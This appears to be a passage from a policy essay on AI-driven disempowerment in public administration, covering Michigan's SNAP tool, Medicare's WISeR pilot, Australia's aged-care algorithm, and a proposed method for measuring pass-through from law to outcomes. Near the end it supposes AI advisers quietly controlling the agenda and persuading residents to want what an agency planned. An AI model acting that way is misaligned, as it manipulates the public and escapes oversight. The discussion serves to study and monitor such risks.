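In March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators about an AI tool that reviews food assistance (SNAP) cases before the state pays benefits. According to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform and flags discrepancies for staff, who remain responsible for every decision. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) quotes Knezek saying the department had already reviewed 17,500 cases with it. About 1.4 million people in Michigan receive SNAP.

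Federal law also requires a person to decide. US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rules allow only state employees hired on merit to determine who is eligible and how much they get. USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lets states use fixed-rule software for some routine work, such as processing a household's periodic report when nothing has changed. States need approval before they use AI, and they must explain how they will audit the system's actions if someone appeals. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, asked the state for records of any such approval in its letter *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026). It also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output, which would affect how well they can check it.

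In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help judge whether Medicare should cover certain treatments, such as electrical nerve stimulation and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, a clinician must review every refusal, while the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible. Software may therefore approve requests, though a person makes the final decision on any refusal. Patients and doctors can appeal if Medicare denies a claim.

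Australia has gone furthest in limiting the human decision-maker. Since November 2025, assessors have interviewed older people who apply for government-funded help at home and entered their answers in a digital tool. One algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and another sets their priority. According to documents that the Australian Department of Health (2026) released under freedom of information law, an official called a delegate makes the legal decision on the funding level but has to use the method in the rules. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* quotes a department official's testimony that the delegate "is not permitted to override the classification generated by the algorithm".

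According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the department says this algorithm uses fixed rules and is not AI. The case therefore shows what can happen when a government removes human judgement, but not how AI models would behave in its place.

### How results could move away from the law

**Fewer people have discretion.** When officials apply a law, thousands of them each have a little discretion. Software moves that discretion to its designers. For Australia's aged care algorithm, experts estimated how much support people would need based on their assessment answers, and those estimates now determine everyone's funding. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* says there is no public evidence that anyone has tested the estimates against the care people turned out to need. Against expert advice, the government removed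 the power to override the results because it wanted them to be consistent.

When a system is wrong, consistency spreads the mistake to every case. Suppose 1,000 officials each have a 5 percent chance of misreading a new rule. If they make their mistakes independently, about 50 will get it wrong, and the applicants affected can compare their results with those of people whose official got it right. If one system with the same 5 percent chance replaces them all, there is a 95 percent chance that everyone gets the right result and a 5 percent chance that nobody does. The average number of errors is the same, but if the system misreads the rule, the rule has no effect, and no applicant has a correct result that would reveal the mistake. Real officials often share a manual or a manager, so their mistakes are not fully independent.

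Kulveit and colleagues consider officials' ability to question or refuse orders a check on the state, and they think governments may prefer AI partly because it would not challenge them. Australia's assessors have already lost some of this ability. They meet applicants and may see that the system's result is wrong, but they can't change it. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, a French account of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation into the system, describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease. The system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs.

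One complaint can't show how common such errors are. But assessors and families can report them, and the Ombudsman found that the department made too little use of complaints to find faults. If AI conducted the interviews too, no assessor would be there to notice errors. An AI system could be designed to flag results that look wrong, but the flags would help only if the people running it acted on them.

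**A target in place of the law's purpose.** The federal government judges how accurately states run SNAP by their *payment error rate*, which is the total of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)* explains that reviewers estimate the rate from a random sample of households in the programme. If a family is entitled to $300 a month, paying it $400 or $200 counts as a $100 error, but wrongly refusing it altogether doesn't count because the family is then not in the sample.

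Under a 2025 federal law, states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay up to 15 percent of the cost of benefits. Michigan's rate rose from 9.53 percent in fiscal year 2024 to 9.89 percent in 2025. A rate that high could cost the state $300 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. Suppose a state has 1,000 doubtful applications for $200 a month each, and 800 of the applicants are eligible. Approving them all adds $40,000 a month in errors, while refusing them all adds none but leaves 800 families without food assistance that the law entitles them to.

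There is no evidence so far that Michigan's tool leads to wrongful refusals, and human officials under the same financial pressure might refuse people too. AI could make the problem worse because it can apply that pressure to every case. Michigan could review only a small number of cases by hand, but Knezek said the tool would let it scan all of them.

The companies in Medicare's pilot have a more direct incentive. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, they earn a share of the savings from refusing requests that don't meet Medicare's criteria. CMS takes back the payment if a patient or doctor wins an appeal, and reduces it if audits find the company's decisions inaccurate. Doctors can also resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense. Suppose a company earns $200 for each refusal that stands, and one in five wrongful refusals is later reversed. A wrongful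 refusal would then bring in $160 on average, before the company's costs and any penalties, while a correct approval would bring in nothing. Whether wrongful refusals are profitable therefore depends largely on how many the audits catch.

The pilot has already changed how much care people receive. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot began. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), visits for epidural steroid injections, a treatment for back pain, fell by 15.0 percent relative to the other states. Visits for the other targeted services fell by 19.5 percent. The pilot did not change Medicare's coverage criteria, so a study of those criteria alone would not detect these declines.

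Neprash says it isn't yet clear whether the care people missed was wasteful or necessary. If it was wasteful, the pilot may have brought results closer to the law. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval, since extra paperwork alone could discourage doctors from offering a treatment.

**Legislators who rely on AI.** Kulveit and colleagues expect legislators to rely on AI to draft and interpret laws. This is riskier if AI also reports on how those laws are working. Suppose a parliament wants to pay people who look after a sick relative or friend. One AI system drafts the law, a second decides who qualifies, and a third reports on the results. If all three take "carer" to mean a relative, friends who provide care will get nothing, but the third system will report that every eligible carer was paid, and legislators will see no reason to change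 the law.

Oversight boards might not catch the mistake either, since reviewers may themselves need AI to understand the system, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Something similar happened without AI when the department in charge of Australia's jobseeker penalties tested its software against outdated rules. But the idea that legislators will come to depend on AI in this way is still a forecast.

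### Reasons to expect less drift

Software may follow the law more faithfully than officials do. The payment cards in Andhra Pradesh brought results closer to what the law required, and the randomized evidence for that is stronger than any forecast of decline. Newer AI might also avoid some of the failures of older software. The Australian program that kept cancelling payments could not read the amended law, but a current AI model could have read it and might have pointed out that "must" had become "may". If AI systems did this reliably, pass-through would rise and the public would gain influence over conditions.

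But the prosecutors who showed mercy in assisted suicide cases demonstrated that following the text more faithfully doesn't always bring results closer to what people want. A system that reliably carries out instructions would also carry out bad ones, so a future government that wanted to use it against the public would not have to persuade thousands of officials to cooperate.

One system should also be easier to audit and correct than thousands of people. An auditor can rerun old cases, changing one fact at a time to see whether the result changes, and a single correction can reach everyone. In Michigan, within two years of its introduction in 2013, an automated system called MiDAS led to fraud charges against more than 40,000 people claiming unemployment benefits. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the cases and found no fraud in 93 percent, according to States Newsroom. The audit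 was thorough, but it came after the agency had demanded money from the people charged.

An audit also requires access and someone willing to carry it out. Rintoul reported in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that nobody had audited Australia's aged care algorithm or consulted on its final version. The department published some of the calculation rules only in October 2026, eleven months after the system began. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, thought the department might still not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. Critics of the Medicare pilot complain that the companies' tools are proprietary, so doctors can't see how they evaluate a claim (TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*).

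Voters may notice bad results even if they know nothing about the software. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection for back pain. More than 60 members of Congress asked the government to wind down the Medicare pilot by the end of 2026, and others introduced resolutions to repeal it, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the pilot. CMS ordered one of the pilot's contractors to correct its slow reviews.

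In Australia, the Ombudsman recommended in October 2026 that the law let assessors override the algorithm. A Senate committee recommended the same, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government announced a new way to have some decisions reviewed, and an independent review of assessments is due in the first half of 2027.

This is evidence that democracies can respond to failures in automated administration, and in both countries the pressure built within a year. But most of the response so far consists of reports, letters and promised reviews. If the Australian Parliament allows overrides, that will be another decision, and jobseekers there have already waited years for officials to use a discretion Parliament granted in 2022. The people affected by these two systems also often had doctors, relatives or advocacy groups to speak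 for them. A family wrongly denied food assistance may assume it was not eligible and never complain.

Another objection is that governments may never have served their citizens as well as the argument assumes. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that states and other large social systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, though in a footnote they claim only some degree of alignment. If Gilens was right that the US government hardly responds to people with low or middle incomes, those people have less influence to lose. Results also diverged from decisions long before AI, as they did with Uganda's school grants.

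The objection need not defeat the argument, which requires only that people have some influence now and that AI would reduce it. But the objection does affect what would count as evidence. Suppose 30 percent of a benefit increase fails to reach people under AI administration. That would be a decline if 10 percent failed to reach them when officials ran the programme, but an improvement if half did. To make this comparison, a government has to measure the loss before it replaces its officials, because it can't do so afterwards.

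## How can a measure cover both decisions and conditions?

Researchers have proposed several ways to track whether people are losing influence to AI, but most cover only one point in the chain from preferences to conditions.

### Proposals for tracking disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues suggest three kinds of political indicator: how complex legislation is, how large a role AI plays in the legal system, policymaking and the security forces, and how much elections and other democratic mechanisms still affect results. The first describes enacted policy, and the second describes how governments make and apply it. Only the third concerns influence itself, and Kulveit and colleagues don't work out how to measure it. They also warn that researchers often have no outside reference point for judging how well a social system serves people.

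AI's role is easier to count, and a website called *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of it for the economy, culture and society. But a forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that such figures don't separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may simply get more done. Similarly, a government that used AI for every benefit claim would get the same adoption score whether the AI applied the law carefully or ignored it.

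*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, instead uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to look at who has the power to decide. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a question no matter what everyone else wants, and *minimal* if losing any one member would end that power. The report proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

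Suppose three officials decide benefit appeals by majority vote. Any two of them can settle an appeal, so there are three minimal coalitions, each with two humans. If an AI system takes one of the seats, two of the three coalitions include it, though every decision still needs at least one human. If the department then lets the AI decide alone, only one minimal coalition is left, and it contains no humans. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion of human agency ends with a single minimal coalition deciding every choice.

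These metrics would show a shift of power from people to AI early, perhaps before any decision changed. They don't measure how anyone uses that power, so a panel of three officials who ignored the public would score well. Researchers would also have to record who decides in practice. In Australia's aged care system, for example, an official formally sets each person's funding level but isn't allowed to override the algorithm.

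Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), such as how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A low override rate may mean that the recommendations are good or that reviewers approve them without looking. The forum post proposes testing reviewers by sending them cases they ought to flag. One reply points out that this would mostly catch the failures testers expect. It could miss a reviewer who notices a mistake but fears liability, or an agency that is slow to act on a correct warning.

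*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human influence as a whole on a scale from 0 to 1. It notes that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, but leaves open how influence is distributed among them. A single number would also be hard to act on, because it could fall when a legislature stopped responding to the public or when an agency stopped following the law.

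### Scoring law and practice separately

The World Bank's Business Ready index, or B-READY, separates the law from what happens under it, though only for business. It scores each economy on its regulatory framework, public services and operational efficiency. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, the regulatory score mostly measures the law, while the other two measure practice. The data come from questionnaires for private-sector experts and surveys of businesses.

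The scores often differ. Italy scores 93.0 for the quality of its rules and 84.9 for public services. Its efficiency score is above 70 but reflects a well-known gap between written rules and what businesses experience, according to eTrade for all. Across the 101 economies in the 2025 edition, the average efficiency score was 10 percent lower than the average for the regulatory framework, according to Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*. In North Macedonia, the rules had improved while efficiency had worsened.

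B-READY then averages the three scores for each topic, which can hide the gap between them. An economy that scores 90 for its rules and 60 on each of the other two gets 70, the same as one that scores 70 on all three. The gap doesn't measure pass-through, because a point for good rules and a point for efficiency measure different things. A change over time, like North Macedonia's, is more informative, but B-READY doesn't compare either score with what the public wants.

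### A design in six steps

To measure influence along the whole chain, researchers have to follow one programme at a time. Suppose a country has 100 counties, and each sets its own monthly allowance to help disabled residents pay for transport. An office independent of the agency that pays the allowance could measure influence as follows.

1. **Choose a condition that the government largely controls.** The amount of money eligible people receive is a good choice because little apart from the law and the agency affects it. Loneliness may matter more to them, but it has too many other causes.

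2. **Before a law takes effect, write down what should change and by when.** If a county raises its rate by $10, eligible residents should be receiving $10 more within three months, and perhaps making one more trip a month within a year. Officials then can't wait and pick whichever condition happened to improve. The forecast also allows the office to calculate pass-through for conditions in other units. If people make only half an extra trip a month, pass-through to trips is 50 percent.

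3. **Record the decision and what people wanted.** The office notes the rate, the eligibility rules and the budget, with their dates. It also surveys residents a year earlier, asking how many dollars the allowance should be, so that preferences and decisions are on the same scale.

4. **Audit a random sample of cases against the text of the law.** Lawyers work out from the facts what each person is due before they see what the agency paid. They don't rely on the agency's own instructions, which may lag behind the law, as they did in Australia. With 300 cases, there is a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example of an error that affects 1 percent of cases. To catch rarer errors, the office should also take separate samples of refusals and cancellations. A sample of 300 from all Australian jobseekers would probably have included nobody whose payment the government had unlawfully cancelled.

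5. **Measure the condition without using the agency's records.** Interviewers ask people who meet the legal criteria what they received, including people who never applied.

6. **Report three figures.** *Decision sensitivity* is how much the county's rate differs for each dollar of difference in what residents want, which is the B of earlier equations. Pass-through is how much the amount people receive differs for each dollar of difference in the rate. *Condition sensitivity* is how much the amount people receive differs for each dollar of difference in what residents want.

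Since effects multiply along the chain, condition sensitivity should roughly equal decision sensitivity times pass-through. The office should still estimate condition sensitivity directly, because a much higher direct estimate may mean that preferences are affecting conditions by another route, such as charities in generous counties topping up the allowance. Something else could also be affecting both opinion and payments, so the evidence that opinion influences payments is stronger if rates change after opinion does.

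### Four years of the allowance

In this invented record, officials handle claims for the first two years and software takes over in the third. The software enrols eligible people automatically, so fewer of them go unpaid. But it often fails to find the county's current rate, and then it pays a national default of $100. The counties' own rates average $100 throughout, though few are exactly $100.

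| What the office records | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Pass-through | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Condition sensitivity | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Average received by eligible people | $80 | $78 | $92 | $95 |
| Payments that don't match the county's rate | 2% | 2% | 39% | 63% |
| Accuracy according to the agency | 98% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

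In year 1, 80 percent of eligible people get their county's rate and 20 percent get nothing. By year 4, 35 percent get their county's rate, 60 percent get the default and 5 percent get nothing. Eligible people therefore receive more on average than they did under the officials. But if a county's voters persuaded it to raise the rate by $10, its eligible residents would get $3.50 more on average, compared with $8 in year 1.

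Decision sensitivity barely changes, so the fall in condition sensitivity comes almost entirely from a drop in pass-through. Researchers who studied the counties' laws would find nothing wrong, and those who studied average payments would find an improvement. The agency reports high accuracy because it checks payments against the programmers' instructions, which include the default.

The office should set the threshold for an alarm before the software arrives. It might decide to investigate if pass-through falls more than a quarter below its average for the first two years, and to raise the alarm if the legal audit confirms the problem. The average was 0.79, so the office would investigate if pass-through fell below about 0.59. That happens in year 3, and the audit finds that 39 percent of payments are wrong, so the office would raise the alarm that year. The country could then correct the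 rates in the software. It wouldn't need to bring back the old system, and the automatic enrolment is worth keeping.

Chance is unlikely to explain a fall this large. If the counties' rates have a standard deviation of $20 and the office interviews 50 eligible people in each county, the sampling error in the year 1 estimate of pass-through would usually be no more than about 0.06.

It also matters that the office compares each year with a fixed baseline. If pass-through fell by only 3 percent a year, it would cross the threshold after ten years, but an office that compared each year only with the one before might never notice.

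### When the agency keeps the records

The agency that applies a law usually also produces the records of how well it does so. In England in the early 2000s, the government gave about 600 health service organizations yearly star ratings, and managers whose organizations missed their targets risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how reported performance quickly improved, with the share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments falling from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004.

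Much of the data came from the organizations that the government was rating. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96 percent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed reported this. Some patients may have misremembered, but inspectors also found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to fall under the eight-minute target. In the altered records, the number of responses jumped at eight minutes and then dropped, instead of declining gradually. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.

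Accurate figures can mislead too. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. An independent survey of new patients would have confirmed that the hospital was meeting its target. To detect this kind of harm, the office also has to measure some conditions that have no target.

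Bevan and Hood accept that some of the improvements may have been real. The National Audit Office found that shorter emergency waits had made patients more satisfied. But nobody systematically audited the data, so nobody knows how much of the improvement was real. When auditors made spot checks at 41 organizations in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood recommend regular audits of the data, in-person inspections, and some randomness in what inspectors check and when, so that managers can't prepare.

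National governments also adjust their figures. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared reported economic growth with growth in night-time light recorded by satellites from 1992 to 2013. Lights tend to increase with economic activity, and a statistics office can't easily fake them. Across 184 countries, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so that true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. The exact figure depends on assumptions about how light relates to economic activity in each country.

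The overstatement was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate. It was also concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't easily check. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies didn't inflate their trade figures, which other parties can verify. This suggests that an independent source may deter governments from publishing false figures as well as expose the false figures they do publish.

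Software could fill an agency's records with mistakes even if nobody meant to deceive. If it wrongly classifies a disabled person as ineligible, the records will make the refusal look correct. An auditor who used the same AI model to read the law might agree with the classification, so the audit office has to judge for itself what the law requires.

### Calling people to ask

A simple independent check is to call people and ask what they received. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, tested this in the Indian state of Telangana, which in 2018 set out to give 5.7 million farmers about $900 million by cheque before the monsoon. Local agricultural officers handed out the cheques. The researchers randomly chose around a quarter of the 498 officers, and the government told those officers that a call centre would ask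 at least 100 of their farmers whether and when the money had arrived.

The call centre reached 22,127 farmers within two weeks. Bank records showed who had cashed a cheque, so the researchers could independently check both the officers and the survey. In the areas without monitoring, 83 percent of farmers eventually got their money. Monitoring raised this by 1.3 percentage points, which cut the number who went without by 7.8 percent. Farmers' answers matched the bank records 88.6 percent of the time. Muralidharan and colleagues thought this accurate enough to identify officers who needed prompting, but perhaps not to justify serious action against them after a single round of calls.

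The improvement came from the announcement. Nearly 95 percent of the cheques that would ever arrive had arrived before officers and their supervisors saw any results. The effect is good for farmers but makes pass-through harder to measure, because officials who know they are being watched do better than the rest. To avoid this problem, the office would have to call people everywhere or keep its choice of places secret.

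Complaints are a poor substitute for calling a random sample of people. Muralidharan and colleagues note that India's subsidized food system serves hundreds of millions of people and, by one estimate, loses 32 percent of its food. It registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016. They suggest that people may not expect a complaint to help.

The independent office can also come under pressure. *Philippines among top 40 percent in regulatory framework* (2024) reports that the World Bank discontinued Doing Business, the predecessor of B-READY, in 2021 after internal reports of irregularities in the data. Asia Times attributes the closure to flaws in the index and the political pressures behind them. A government that wants to hide a fall in pass-through could cut the office's budget or replace its head, so it would be safer if universities or journalists could repeat the survey.

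### Costs and false alarms

The phone calls in Telangana cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached farmers. The extra money came to about $1 million, so the calls cost roughly $36,000 in total, or less than $2 per farmer surveyed. Interviews would cost far more in a rich country, and 5,000 a year are needed for the transport allowance. The legal audit would take one lawyer about eight months, at four hours for each of 300 cases.

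A government with hundreds of programmes couldn't afford to do this for all of them. It could follow a few large ones permanently and choose others at random each year. Some of the data may already exist. The Welsh Government's *Measuring and monitoring democratic health* counts institutional responsiveness as one of six dimensions of democratic health, and sorts possible indicators by whether Wales already collects them.

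Following many programmes also produces false alarms. If an office tests 20 programmes a year and each test has a 5 percent chance of showing a drop that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given year is 64 percent. Requiring a drop in two consecutive years would remove most of these, but people would wait another year for help when the drop was real. The legal audit is a faster check, because lawyers can look at more cases as soon as the first figure seems wrong.

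Recessions and epidemics cause a different kind of false alarm. Suppose a parliament pays hospitals to shorten waiting times just before an epidemic fills the wards. Waiting times rise, and pass-through appears to be zero or negative, although waits might have been even longer without the money. In a recession, claims may pile up under any system. If pass-through falls by 0.20 in counties with the new software and by 0.17 in counties where officials still handle claims, the software probably accounts for only about 0.03 of the fall.

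This comparison, like the one in Indiana, is possible only if some places keep the old system for a while. A government that switches every county to new software on the same day can't make the comparison, even if it has recorded a good baseline.

### What the three figures would miss

Boudreaux describes *agenda control*, in which an AI system casts no vote but shapes the options people see. He thinks the resulting loss of human influence would be practically invisible. Suppose an AI adviser offers every county a choice between allowances of $90, $100 and $110, and never mentions free buses. Counties could follow residents' wishes on the rate perfectly, and decision sensitivity would stay high. Pollsters wouldn't ask about free buses either if nobody had raised the idea. To detect agenda control, someone would have to look for missing options, perhaps by asking disabled people or other countries'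 transport officials what they would propose.

The design also takes preferences as given. If AI systems persuaded residents to want whatever the agency already planned, all three figures could look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing how well AI can influence people emotionally and monitoring its effect on users. Researchers would then at least know when preference surveys had become less meaningful.

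Where nearly everyone wants the same thing, the office can't estimate decision or condition sensitivity. It can still measure pass-through, because it can use any change in the law, whatever prompted it. The office should also report pass-through separately for small groups that the system may treat differently, such as people without a listed phone number.

The design also leaves out whole areas of government. The first step excludes conditions such as economic growth, and military and intelligence agencies are unlikely to let outsiders audit a random sample of their work. Readers could infer little about these agencies from good figures for transport allowances, even though security is one of the areas where Kulveit and colleagues think AI could reduce a state's dependence on its people.

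Finally, the figures describe current influence and can't show whether people could recover it after losing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it requires keeping people who have the necessary knowledge. To test this for the transport allowance, officials in one county could handle every claim by hand for a month each year.
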